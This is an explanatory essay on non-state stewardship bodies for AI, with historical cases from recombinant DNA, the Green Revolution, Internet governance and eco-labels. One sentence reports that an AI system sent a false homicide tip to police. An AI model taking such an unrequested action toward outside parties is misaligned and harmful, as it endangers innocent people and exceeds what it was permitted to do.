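# Non-State Stewardship Bodies for Artificial Intelligence and Other Transformative Technologies

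## What is a non-state stewardship body, and why propose one for AI?

A non-state stewardship body is an institution that guides how a technology enters society for the benefit of people other than its own members, owners or funders. It is not part of a government or run for its owners' profit. Foundations, trusts, standards bodies and citizens' assemblies can all serve as stewardship bodies. People who work on artificial intelligence have proposed such bodies because they expect AI to become a transformative technology, meaning one that changes the economy and society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They also doubt that companies and governments alone will handle the change well.

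The word "stewardship" comes from the running of estates. A steward looks after something that belongs to others and answers to them for its condition. Governance is a much broader term. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) uses it for all the laws, guidance, norms and informal mechanisms meant to manage how people develop, deploy and use AI systems. This includes both criminal statutes and a company's private rules about testing. Stewardship is one role within governance, distinguished by whose interests the steward is supposed to serve. A ministry can also be a steward, so "non-state" limits the term to bodies outside government.

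Social scientists commonly sort organisations into three sectors. The state taxes people and makes rules that bind everyone in its territory. The market consists of firms that sell things and pass the profit to their owners. Everything else, from charities and universities to churches and professional associations, falls into the third sector, or civil society. Most third-sector organisations are not stewardship bodies in the sense used here. A trade union, for example, works for its members. The boundaries between sectors are also blurry, since some charities live mostly on government contracts and some non-profits own very profitable companies. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues instead divide power among People, the State and Enterprises, and add certain advanced AI systems as a fourth actor, with no separate category for stewardship bodies.

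### The legal forms

A foundation is a non-profit body with its own assets and a fixed purpose. A board runs it and nobody owns it, so no shareholders can sell it or vote the board out. In many countries a public official can step in if the board abandons the purpose. In the United States that is usually a state attorney general, who oversees many other charities too.

A purpose trust achieves a similar result by having trustees hold property, often shares in a company, for a stated purpose rather than for named people. In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries can go to court if the trustees neglect them. A purpose trust has no such beneficiaries, so the laws that allow one often provide for an enforcer who can go to court instead. The trust that appoints directors at the AI company Anthropic is a purpose trust.

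A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies register, only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, so the public it is meant to benefit has no way to do so. The form matters here because a stewardship body may control such a company, as the OpenAI Foundation does.

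Industries sometimes create self-regulatory organisations, which write and enforce rules for their own members, in some cases under a government agency. For example, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority can fine American stockbrokers or bar them from the trade, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. A self-regulatory organisation is a steward only to the extent that its rules protect outsiders, and its members have reason to prefer mild rules.

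A citizens' assembly is more a procedure than a legal form. People chosen by lottery hear evidence, deliberate, make recommendations and then disband. Another institution has to convene them and decide what to do with their recommendations.

### Who decides about frontier AI in late 2026

A few frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable general-purpose models, currently make most of the decisions that a stewardship body would want to influence. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) lists those decisions as what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards, and when to release it. In the United States, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes a largely hands-off federal government and companies that regulate themselves, an arrangement that President Trump endorsed in September in a voluntary accord, the "Joint Commitment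 on Frontier Responsibilities". The government still controls exports of advanced chips, and it intervenes when something alarms it. After Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, the White House told AI companies that reporting such incidents and repairing the harm was "not optional". Non-state bodies have a formal say only where they hold rights over a particular company.

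### The argument for a third kind of institution

The general case for stewardship bodies runs in five steps:

1. How AI enters society depends on the people who make the decisions, and on the pressures those people are under.
2. Firms decide under pressure from competitors and investors.
3. Governments are slow, short of technical expertise and confined within borders, and they can misuse the power that the technology gives them.
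4. A body with no owners to pay and no elections to win is free of both sets of pressures.
5. Such a body could therefore guide the technology better than firms or governments do.

The claim about firms is the easiest to support. A company that holds back a model for three more months of testing bears the whole cost of the delay and loses some customers to a rival, while most of the benefit goes to strangers. Even well-meaning companies face this problem. VandeHei and Allen report that all the leading companies are pressing ahead even as their own leaders, especially Anthropic's, warn of catastrophic risks. Chesterman adds that technology companies now accept regulation in theory but oppose specific proposals.

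There is also plenty of evidence that governments struggle to govern AI, much of it in Chesterman's essay. The European Union took three years to adopt its AI Act after proposing it, and when ChatGPT appeared partway through, legislators had to rush to add rules for generative AI. A group of government experts on autonomous weapons has met every year since 2017 with halting progress, and the states most able to field such weapons have tended to be the least willing to accept even non-binding commitments. Participation in international efforts is also uneven. The United Nations estimated in 2024 that only the seven members of the G7 had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, and that about a hundred countries had joined none. National policy can also reverse quickly. In January 2025 the Biden administration put export controls on the weights (the numbers that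 make up a trained system) of certain advanced models, and the next administration declined to enforce the rule.

A recent dispute also illustrates the worry about misuse. Early in 2026, Anthropic fell out publicly with the US Department of Defense after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked that the military not use the company's Claude model for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance. People who fear state power will recognize the danger, but the party trying to set the limit was a private company, which offers little reassurance to those who also accept the argument's claims about firms.

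These failings are common but not inevitable. Chesterman cites the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as a case where states acted quickly and succeeded, and he insists that they still have formidable powers over markets, chips and the firms themselves. This weakens the case for a third institution. If the complaint is that governments have power but use it late or badly, replacing them with a body that has no power is not an obvious improvement.

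The argument is weakest where it assumes that a body free of both pressures would be better, since such a body could still lack good incentives. A board that answers to neither customers nor voters can be lazy, dogmatic or simply wrong, and it can stay that way for a long time, because firms and governments also learn of their mistakes through lost sales and lost elections. The board would need another form of accountability, usually a duty to explain its decisions to someone who can impose consequences. The argument has no account of who that would be.

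That freedom is not secure either. A body that oversees frontier AI needs money and people who understand the technology, and the companies it oversees have a great deal of both. This is how capture happens, where an overseer comes to serve those it oversees or those who fund it. Much of the appeal of a third institution comes from comparing firms and governments as they are with a stewardship body as its founders describe it. A fair comparison would use a real foundation, with donors, a payroll and a board whose members know each other socially.

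The argument for a stewardship body also leaves out how the body would get power. Chesterman makes a version of this objection in his review of Matthijs Maas's *Architectures of Global AI Governance*. He finds the word "we" more than 400 times in the book's 600-odd pages, and objects that showing why "we" need global governance of AI does not explain why the states and companies that hold power would create it. A stewardship body that did acquire power would still need legitimacy, which is the right to make rules for others and not just the ability, and theories of legitimacy disagree about whether good results can ever confer that right.

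A more modest case for a stewardship body holds up better against these objections. In this version, the body would be one more independent centre of influence, not the one in charge, and the question is only whether adding it would improve on companies and governments alone. Political scientists call it polycentric governance when several partly independent centres check one another, with no single authority above them. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues want AI governance built this way, with checks and balances among their four actors. Maas is also drawn to it, because scattered institutions can experiment and learn from each other. Chesterman finds that optimism hard to share when the legitimacy of international law may be at its lowest point. Even in this modest role, a stewardship body would need some means of checking the others.

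### Where its power could come from

A body with no army, no taxes and no product to sell has roughly five sources of power open to it.

The strongest form of control a stewardship body can have over a company is ownership, or the right to appoint its directors. The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark owns a little over a quarter of the drug maker Novo Nordisk but holds about three quarters of the votes. In October 2025, after disagreeing with the foundation about who should sit on the board, the company's chair and its other independent directors announced that they would leave, and the foundation's chair took over. The foundation did not need to persuade anyone because it had enough votes to choose the board. However, those votes give it no say over any other drug company.

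Certification can cover a whole industry, but only if the industry cooperates. The certifying body sets a standard, inspects applicants and licenses a mark to those that pass. The Orthodox Union, a Jewish organisation in New York, does this for kosher food. Manufacturers let its inspectors into their factories because many shoppers will not buy a product without the symbol, and without that demand the inspectors would have no leverage. For AI, the demand might come from corporate customers, insurers or regulators.

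A body with money can create things that neither firms nor governments would pay for. In 1999 the Gates Foundation pledged $750 million towards what became Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccines in poor countries. But money is much less useful for stopping things. A donor can fund safety research at a university but has no obvious way to pay a rich company to slow down.

Some bodies have only knowledge and moral authority. Starting in 1957, the Pugwash Conferences brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss nuclear weapons, work for which the organization shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. It had no vote in any negotiation. Any influence it had came from its participants' understanding of the weapons, which some of them had helped build, and from governments' willingness to listen.

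A public mandate is the claim to speak for the people a decision affects. In 2017, Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, made up of 99 randomly chosen members of the public and a judge as chair, recommended that the country liberalise its abortion law, and about two thirds of voters agreed in a referendum the next year. But the assembly's mandate came partly from the state, because parliament had set it up and the government had to call the referendum. *Reimagining Democracy for AI* argues for using the method across borders, through representative deliberations and "democracy-as-a-service", to make decisions about AI that no single country can make alone. A global assembly would have no world parliament to set it up or global referendum to approve its recommendations.

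Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues distinguish economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical power. A stewardship body might gain some of the first four, but it has nothing to match physical power. Apart from ownership, each of its sources of power works only while others choose to cooperate.

### The 2024 design hackathon

Proposals for new AI institutions vary widely, and a two-day hackathon in San Francisco gives a good sample of them. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports early-stage science and technology, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, held the event on 5 and 6 February 2024 to design institutions for transformative AI. Sixty-one people took part, including mentors and judges. The organisers' report, *Existential Hope Transformative AI Institution Design Hackathon* (Erkers, 2024), describes how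 participants listed 36 goals, considered how well existing institutions served those goals, and voted on where the need was greatest. Global governance and cooperation received the most votes, with 40, ahead of ethical and safe development with 31. Teams then developed nine prototypes.

A panel of six scored each prototype from 1 to 100 on three criteria: relevance and expected impact, practical feasibility, and the quality of the prototype. Three of the judges came from the two host organisations and one from Anthropic. No criterion covered accountability or what would entitle the new body to its role. Erkers does not sort the prototypes by source of power, so the last column below is an inference from their stated aims.

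| Prototype | What it was to do | Likely source of power |
|---|---|---|
| Flourishing Foundation (winner) | Measure well-being and certify AI products | Certification |
| Global Deliberation Coordinator (shared second) | Convene representative global deliberations | Public mandate |
| Scenario Planning Institution (shared second) | Model neglected AI futures for the public | Knowledge |
| Evals for Evals Institute | Certify the organisations that test AI systems | Certification, with EU backing |
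| World Convention on Transformative AI | Prepare a conference of governments | Knowledge; the rest from states |
| Common Knowledge Generator | Publish verified information on complex issues | Knowledge |
| Delphi Collaboration Protocol | Build shared world models for decision-makers | Knowledge |
| Open Source BCI Project | Write an open operating system for brain-computer interfaces | None over others; it makes a tool |
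| SECHI Institute | Build simulation software for managing the Earth | Knowledge |

Most of the teams wanted to inform people who already had power. None set out to own part of an AI company or to appoint its directors, which is the one source of power that does not depend on anyone's goodwill. The hackathon lasted only two days and favored projects that a small team could mock up in that time, so these choices may reflect the format as much as the participants' convictions.

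The winning Flourishing Foundation had the most concrete plan for influencing companies. It would first research what human flourishing consists of and use the results to publish a well-being index. It would then use the index to build a "Flourishing Certification", a rating of organisations and AI models that would update as users rated them. A fellowship, an incubator and eventually a venture studio, which creates companies of its own, would support people trying to build products that scored well. Three months later, *Designing Governance for Transformative AI* (Duettmann and Erkers, 2024) described the foundation as an "innovation lab" that translates research, incubates products and builds a movement. The post still includes a well-being measure to replace "engagement" as the test of a product's success, but it does not mention certification, the part of the plan that would have put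 some pressure on companies.

The winner received $10,000 and the two runners-up $5,000 each. Duettmann and Erkers, who both worked for the Foresight Institute, wrote in May 2024 that all three were "currently being incubated into real-world institutions".

One of them clearly became an organisation. The Flourishing Systems Foundation uses the web address that the Foresight Institute's *The Flourishing Foundation at the Transformative AI Hackathon* gave for the winner, and its co-founder and executive director, Mingzhu He, was on the winning team. It calls itself an operating foundation, meaning it runs its own programmes instead of mainly making grants. The Flourishing Foundation's *Incubating Human Tech* reports that it has run a six-week pilot incubator for 27 technology teams. It also holds salons and working sessions. The Flourishing Systems Foundation's *Metrics with a Soul* describes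 it as still designing its "Systemic Flourishing Indicators", and the certification seems never to have launched.

The runners-up are harder to trace. The scenario-planning team, which Duettmann and Erkers call the Transformative Simulations Research Institute, has no visible record under either name, and neither does the Global Deliberation Coordinator. Work on the idea behind the Coordinator continues, however. Aviv Ovadya, one of its team members, now runs the AI & Democracy Foundation, whose staff have between them designed or led more than 30 deliberative processes for governments and public utilities and helped several frontier AI companies with pilots. Ovadya was already a research fellow at newDemocracy, an organisation that promotes citizens' deliberation, when he came to the hackathon, and no public evidence links the foundation to the prize.

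## How have such bodies fared with earlier technologies?

Scientists, foundations, engineers and campaigners have tried to steer technologies without holding office or running a business. Four of these efforts are well documented: the biologists' pause on gene splicing in the 1970s, the Rockefeller Foundation's crop research, the organisations that look after the Internet's standards and names, and the eco-labels for timber and fish. Logging and fishing are not new technologies, but the eco-labels are included here because researchers have measured their effects carefully and certification was a popular idea at the 2024 hackathon.

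### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have spliced together from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could make human cells cancerous in a lab dish. Microbiologists who heard about the plan urged Berg to drop it, and early the next year he did. According to Peterson's *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (2010), part of the problem was training, since most people entering the field knew little microbiology, including the routine precautions that keep researchers from infecting themselves.

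By the summer of 1973 new enzymes had made splicing DNA much easier, and scientists at a conference that June asked the National Academy of Sciences, a private non-profit that advises the US government, to study the hazards. The Academy gave the task to Berg. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and eight colleagues published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, that asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The signers also called for an international meeting and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that funds most American biomedical research, to set up a committee to write guidelines. They admitted that they were acting on "potential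 rather than demonstrated risk".

According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone complied, although nobody had to. It helped that the signers were leaders of the field and were giving up experiments of their own. Others added pressure. Peterson mentions a company that shipped its enzymes with a printed notice forbidding buyers to use them for the deferred experiments, and Britain's Medical Research Council in effect banned the same work.

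The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. Of the 153 people there, 133 were molecular biologists, 16 were journalists and 4 were lawyers. The scientists agreed that there were hazards but not on what they were, and some would not call any experiment dangerous for fear of making the pause permanent. Berg later said that the debate turned when someone suggested grading experiments by risk and matching the precautions to the grade. Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, also proposed breeding bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. A law professor's talk on how courts might hold scientists liable for accidents helped to focus the participants' attention.

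The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment, ranging from lab coats and a ban on eating at the bench to airlocks and showers on the way out. It also listed experiments that nobody should do yet, including work with toxin genes and with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

The recommendations went to the NIH, whose committee promptly weakened them. After forty-eight biologists signed a protest and Berg also objected, the committee tightened the draft, and the NIH issued it in June 1976. Peterson points out that the NIH was an odd choice for the job because it had no legal authority to regulate anyone, had too few staff to check laboratories, and funded the research it was supposed to restrain. But it had scientists' respect and the power to withhold grants. Members of Congress introduced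 several bills to regulate the research, but all of them failed, partly because scientists lobbied against them. Workshops in 1977 and 1978 concluded that the worst fears would not come true, and the NIH gradually relaxed the rules.

Researchers in a competitive field stopped promising work at the request of a committee with no power over them, and most of them accepted rules afterwards. This was remarkable coordination, but how much it improved safety is much harder to judge, because the hazards turned out to be small and there was no catastrophe for the guidelines to prevent.

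Critics object mainly to who was invited and what they could discuss. Berg chose the participants after consulting a small circle of colleagues. The organisers invited one member of Science for the People, a left-wing scientists' group that wanted the public involved, but when that person could not come, they turned down the more junior member proposed as a substitute. The group sent an open letter instead, which Brenner said most people "just read and threw away". *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) describes how the organisers also kept biological weapons off the agenda, although one of the conference's working groups had asked for a treaty banning the military use of altered microbes. The Soviet Union had already begun a secret programme to make weapons with recombinant DNA.

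Debate over whether people should alter human heredity faded as well. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* traces how American debate moved in these years from the ethics of human genetic engineering to laboratory leaks and who should regulate them. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, argue that this is a general problem with the Asilomar model, in which the people who develop a technology decide which of its risks count and the public can only react. In a fiftieth-anniversary essay, partly republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, the historian Ben Hurlbut concedes that self-regulation secured scientists' autonomy for a while but thinks it later bred distrust.

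Berg answered that the meeting succeeded because it stuck to plausible risks that technical experts could do something about. He is probably right about the meeting, since four days of argument over weapons and eugenics might well have produced no guidelines. But that doesn't mean the other questions needed no forum, and scientists' fear that outsiders would wreck the research looks exaggerated given what happened in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

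In 1976 Cambridge's city council halted certain experiments for three months and appointed a review board of residents, among them clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor. The board asked for the NIH's rules plus some additional ones, such as health monitoring for laboratory workers, rather than a ban. The council turned this advice into a city ordinance that also prohibited the most dangerous class of work. Baltimore, who worked in Cambridge at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), complained that the city was forbidding experiments that the NIH allowed. The National Library of Medicine's history overlooks the ordinance when it says that none of the legal controls proposed in the 1970s became law.

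But the ordinance also covered a gap that Asilomar had left. The NIH's leverage came from grants, which private companies did not take. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) reports that commercial work soon made up at least 95% of the technique's use. When the biotechnology firm Biogen looked for an American site in 1980, its managers chose Cambridge despite the stricter rules, partly to be near Harvard and MIT and partly because the political fight there was over, while neighbouring towns were still unpredictable. Biogen accepted inspections and fees in return for permission that would not be reconsidered every year. Some Californian firms looked for lenient towns instead. Still, about ninety communities around Boston had passed their own rules by 2024, and the region has the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world.

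### The Rockefeller Foundation and the Green Revolution

Unlike Berg's committee, which had only its reputation to work with, the Rockefeller Foundation had money from the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller, who endowed it in 1913. In 1943 it used some of this money to start a programme with the Mexican government to raise crop yields. It sent its own scientists to breed better wheat and maize and to train Mexican colleagues. The Rockefeller Archive Center's *The Rockefeller Foundation's Mexican Agriculture Program, 1943-1965* notes that the staff concentrated from the start on methods that would work in other regions and climates.

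In 1960 the foundation joined the Ford Foundation and others in setting up the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines. The Mexican programme grew into a similar institute for wheat and maize a few years later, and further institutes opened in Nigeria and Colombia. Since 1971 a consortium of mostly government donors, now called CGIAR, has supported the network. Much of what the institutes added was scale. *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) estimates that India's national rice programme made a few dozen crosses between varieties a year around 1960, while the rice institute averaged more than 2,500 a year in its early years.

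The best-known new varieties were short, stiff plants that could carry heavy heads of grain without falling over. Nobody owned them, so farmers could save the seed, replant it and sell it to neighbours. The varieties therefore spread without a company's permission and often without much government help.

To measure the effect, Gollin and colleagues first compared crops for which the institutes had released improved varieties with crops that did not yet have any, across 90 developing countries. The release dates depended on the institutes' research, not on how well any one country was doing, which makes it easier to separate the effect of the seeds from that of general progress. They then combined the gain for each crop with what each country had been growing beforehand to estimate the seeds' effect on whole economies.

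They found that the new varieties raised food-crop yields by 44% between 1965 and 2010. If the Green Revolution had come ten years later, income per person in the developing world would have been 17% lower in 2010, and the population there would have been about 223 million larger, because birth rates fell as incomes rose. The lost output would have totaled roughly $83 trillion, about one year of world production.

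These enormous estimates are for the value of the seeds, not the foundation's contribution. Aid agencies paid for much of the later research, governments built irrigation, and some plant breeding would have happened anyway. (While working on early drafts, Gollin also served on a CGIAR panel that assesses the impact of CGIAR's research.) Even so, if the foundation brought the seeds forward by only a year or two, this would still be one of the best uses of private money on record.

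The gains were uneven, coming first to irrigated rice land in Asia and the main wheat regions of Asia and Latin America. Improved cassava and sorghum, which many poorer farmers grow, came later and brought smaller gains. Harwood (2009), in *Peasant Friendly Plant Breeding and the Early Years of the Green Revolution*, discusses the common complaint that the programmes produced technology unsuited to peasant farmers. The early Mexican wheats did best with large amounts of nitrogen fertiliser, which a farmer with a few acres might not be able to afford. SourceWatch's *Mexican Agricultural Program*, an entry in a wiki critical of corporate influence, adds that the work increased inequality, reduced the variety of crops grown and damaged the environment.

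Gollin and colleagues found that the new varieties tended to reduce the amount of land in agriculture. This economic evidence counts against one environmental objection, since many people expected more profitable farming to expand into forests. It does not address water pollution or the loss of local varieties.

The objection about power is harder to answer with a yield estimate. A board of trustees in New York chose a path for agriculture in countries where none of them had to live with the results. They acted partly for humanitarian reasons and partly because of the Cold War, since American officials feared that hungry peasants would turn to communism. Mexico's government agreed to the programme and farmers could refuse the seed, but labourers who lost work when a richer neighbour expanded had not consented and had nowhere to complain.

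### The Internet's standards and names

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the technical standards that let different networks exchange data. It has no formal membership, and its mailing lists, where most of the work happens, are free to join. Anyone can post a draft. A working group debates it, and when the chair judges that the group has reached "rough consensus", the draft goes out for wider comment and then to a committee of senior engineers for approval.

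The IETF works by rough consensus rather than majority vote. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (2014), by long-time participant Pete Resnick, explains that the group must consider and answer every technical objection but does not have to satisfy the objector. A single person with an unanswered objection can therefore hold up a popular draft, but an objection the group has already dealt with cannot block a draft even if a hundred people repeat it. At meetings the chair sometimes asks people to hum for or against a proposal, which gives a sense of the room without producing a count that could be mistaken for a vote. Anyone who thinks the chair has misjudged the consensus can appeal.

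The IETF cannot make anyone use its standards. Companies adopt them because a device that cannot communicate with other devices is of little use. A weakness of the process is that it favours people who can spend years on a mailing list, many of whom work for large technology companies.

Internet names are different because someone has to keep the list. If two organisations held the same address, nobody would know where a message would go. For years Jon Postel, a computer scientist in California, managed the top level of the list under contracts with the US government. In 1998 the government handed the job to a new non-profit, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which signs contracts with the registries that run endings such as .com and .org. The Commerce Department kept a contract with ICANN, which gave the United States a say that no other country had.

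American oversight of ICANN became awkward after 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how much American intelligence agencies were spying on Internet traffic. In 2014 the Commerce Department offered to give up its oversight, provided that no other government or group of governments took its place. Engineers, businesses, civil-society groups and governments spent two years on a plan. It gave the groups that make up ICANN's community the power to reject its budget and dismiss its directors. Four American states sued to stop the handover, but a federal judge refused to block it, and the department's contract with ICANN lapsed on 1 October 2016.

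### The attempted sale of .org

Three years later ICANN had to decide whether a non-profit could sell off the .org domain, which it had been looking after. The domain dates from 1985, and charities and campaign groups use it heavily. In 2002 ICANN chose the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes the Internet and supports the IETF, to run it. The society created a second non-profit, the Public Interest Registry (PIR), to do so. PIR took in nearly $95 million in 2018 and passed more than $48 million of that to the Internet Society.

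In 2019 ICANN proposed to remove the limit on what PIR could charge for a .org name. IP Twins' *ORG* (2020) counted 3,252 public comments against the change and 6 in favour, and ICANN went ahead anyway. That November the Internet Society announced that it had agreed to sell PIR to Ethos Capital, a newly formed private equity firm, for a little over $1.1 billion.

ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020) describes the terms of the sale. The Internet Society would receive an endowment of about $1 billion. PIR would become a for-profit company with no further duty to support the society or any charitable purpose, and it would have to repay a $360 million loan that helped pay for its own purchase. ICANN had no contract with the Internet Society and could not tell it what to do with its property. But PIR's contract required ICANN's consent to a change of control, and ICANN could withhold that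 consent only on reasonable grounds.

Letters of protest began arriving within two days. Demonstrators brought a petition to ICANN's offices in Los Angeles in January 2020, and the board held a public forum in March. Ethos and PIR responded to the objections by offering new contractual commitments to limit price rises until June 2027, pay into a community fund of unstated size, and create a "Stewardship Council" that could veto changes to PIR's policies on censorship and users' data.

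ICANN's board was not convinced by the council. PIR's own directors would have had to approve the council's members, so it could have acted for the owners it was meant to restrain. ICANN would also have had to enforce the commitments, even though PIR already had a mission and an advisory council that served much the same purpose internally.

California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, supervised ICANN because it is a non-profit registered in the state. The NonProfit Times' *California AG Questioning The Sale of .ORG* reports that his office sent ICANN 35 questions in January, some about the earlier decision to lift the price limit. On 15 April Becerra wrote again, saying that little was known about Ethos or its investors, that the loan could put the registry at risk, and that ICANN "must exercise its authority to withhold approval". He added that he would take whatever action was necessary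 to protect non-profits.

The next day ICANN and PIR agreed to extend the deadline for a decision from 20 April to 4 May. Gizmodo's *Sale of .ORG Registry to Private Equity Vampires Stalled* relayed a report that the letter had unnerved ICANN. EPIC's *ICANN Delays .ORG Sale After California Attorney General Objects* (2020) records that Marc Rotenberg, the privacy group's president at the time and a former chair of PIR, called the secrecy around the deal "a failure of process".

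On 30 April the board refused consent, citing the debt, PIR's change into a for-profit company, Ethos's lack of experience, its refusal to say exactly who its investors were, and the untested council. Officials in Pennsylvania, where PIR is registered, had not yet approved the conversion. The board said that Becerra's letter supported the decision but did not determine it. Murphy (2020) reported in *"Dangerous precedent" as ICANN rejects $1.13 billion .org buyout* that Ethos said the refusal set a "dangerous precedent".

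The Internet Society's trustees could sincerely believe that the sale served their mission, because nearly all the society's money came from one product and a $1 billion endowment would have paid for its work for decades. But the people who depended on .org had no vote, and the society's non-profit status did not prevent it from agreeing to the sale. The sale failed because a contract required the consent of ICANN, another non-profit, which refused. ICANN had ignored almost every commenter a year earlier, and a state official, Becerra, was now watching it. It is impossible to know whether ICANN would have refused without him. Its board's reasons were enough to justify the refusal, but the board had not acted on them before his letter came.

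### The Forest and Marine Stewardship Councils

Environmental groups, timber traders and others founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993, after governments at the 1992 Earth Summit failed to agree on a binding forest treaty. Its members vote in three equally weighted chambers, for environmental, social and economic interests. Unilever, then one of the world's largest buyers of frozen fish, and the conservation group WWF set up the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) in 1997.

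Each council writes its own standard and licenses its own label, but independent auditors do the inspecting. A forest owner or fishery hires an auditor, who can pass the applicant, fail it, or pass it provided that it fixes certain problems. Certificates last about five years, with regular checks in between. Every company that handles the wood or fish on its way to the shop also needs a certificate, to prevent mixing with uncertified goods. The MSC gets most of its income from fees for the use of its logo.

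This arrangement has two built-in conflicts of interest. The applicant chooses and pays the auditor, who wants to be hired again, and a council that depends on logo fees earns more when more products qualify.

The effect of certification is hard to measure because well-run forests qualify most easily. In a simple comparison, good management that was already there would look like a result of certification. The better studies pair certified forests with similar uncertified ones (matching) and compare how each group changed over time (difference-in-differences).

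The results for forests are mixed. *Does eco-certification stem tropical deforestation?* (Allen Blackman, Leonard Goff and Marisol Rivera Planter, 2018) used this design in Mexico and found no detectable effect of FSC certification on deforestation. *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia* (Daniela Miteva, Colby Loucks and Subhrendu Pattanayak, 2015) compared villages around certified and uncertified logging areas in Kalimantan. Certification cut deforestation by 5 percentage points between 2000 and 2008 and made air pollution 31% less common. It had no clear effect on fires and slightly increased the area of forest with holes in it.

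In *Impacts of nonstate, market-driven governance on Chilean forests* (2016), Robert Heilmayr and Eric Lambin compared the FSC, a rival label, and a moratorium that companies had agreed with campaigners. The three schemes reduced the clearing of natural forest on participating land by between 2% and 23%. The more collaborative schemes did better than the more confrontational ones.

The evidence on fish is weaker. *Eco-Label Conveys Reliable Information on Fish Stock Health to Seafood Consumers* (Gutiérrez et al., 2012) compared 45 certified stocks with 179 uncertified ones and found that 74% of the certified stocks were above the size that gives the largest sustainable catch, against 44% of the others. *Evaluation and legal assessment of certified seafood* (Froese and Proelss, 2012) reported that 31% of the stocks certified by the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) with usable data were overfished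 and still being fished too heavily. The MSC disputed the paper's definition of "overfished".

These two results differ less than they seem to, since Gutiérrez and colleagues also found about a quarter of certified stocks below their benchmark. Together they suggest that a shopper who chooses labeled fish will usually get fish from a healthier stock. Neither study can show whether the label made the stock healthier, because a fishery whose stock has already recovered is more likely to apply.

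Both councils also have trouble reaching the worst offenders. Most FSC-certified forest is in Europe and North America, while most deforestation is in the tropics. A logger who clears land for cattle and sells to buyers who don't ask for a label loses nothing by forgoing certification.

### What the successes shared, and how AI differs

Each body that changed what people did controlled something they wanted. Biologists wanted NIH grants and the respect of their colleagues, and farmers wanted better seed. Manufacturers want their devices to work with everyone else's. PIR needed ICANN's consent. The eco-labels work to the extent that buyers insist on them, which may partly explain why their measured effects vary so much.

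Governments were also involved in each case. The Asilomar rules had force because a government agency adopted them, Mexico was a partner in Rockefeller's programme, the United States set up the arrangement that gave ICANN its role, and a state official helped to save .org. The non-state bodies still mattered, since the scientists acted before any agency did and the foundation began large-scale breeding when few poor countries had programmes of their own. But they mostly started things that governments later backed, and their record offers little support for the idea that such a body could manage alone.

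AI is a harder case, most obviously because of its cost. The Rockefeller Foundation could reach the forefront of plant breeding with some scientists and experimental fields, but no foundation could do the same in frontier AI today. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Stanger, 2026) proposes a federation of libraries and other civic institutions that would run small AI systems under local control. A first group of 100 to 150 institutions would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years, which philanthropy could afford, and the full network would cost $50 billion to $75 billion over five. The largest cloud companies are expected to spend about $700 billion on infrastructure this year alone. Stanger's federation might give people an alternative for everyday use, but it would not give anyone a say over the most capable models.

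AI also moves quickly, and its developers have more to lose by waiting. The 23 months between Berg's letter and the NIH guidelines were tolerable because the riskiest experiments had stopped in the meantime and nobody yet had a product to sell. The Future of Life Institute tried to repeat both the Asilomar conference and the pause for AI. It held a conference at the same site in 2017, which produced 23 principles, and in March 2023 it published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Blue and Hogan see this as a repeat of the Asilomar model, with the same faults. A more practical difference is that most people who signed the 2023 letter, unlike Berg and his co-signers, could not stop the work by stopping their own, and no leading company paused.

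The concentration of AI in a few firms could make a steward's job easier, because five companies are simpler to watch than thousands of laboratories. The NIH was effective in the 1970s because so much of the research depended on this one funder. But the NIH was a public agency, whereas the leading AI firms raise their own money, own or rent their own computers and employ many of the people who understand the systems best.

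In September 2026, more than 30 countries, led by Finland and Norway, called for mandatory testing of frontier models and suggested exploring a new international institution. *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) supports the testing but favors a network modeled on the Internet's over a single overseer. The Internet never had one authority in charge. The IETF, ICANN and the regional bodies that hand out numerical addresses each took a narrow job. After the Morris worm, a self-spreading program, disrupted much of the Internet in 1988, separate incident-response teams formed in many countries and sectors, and in 1990 they set up a forum to share what they learned.

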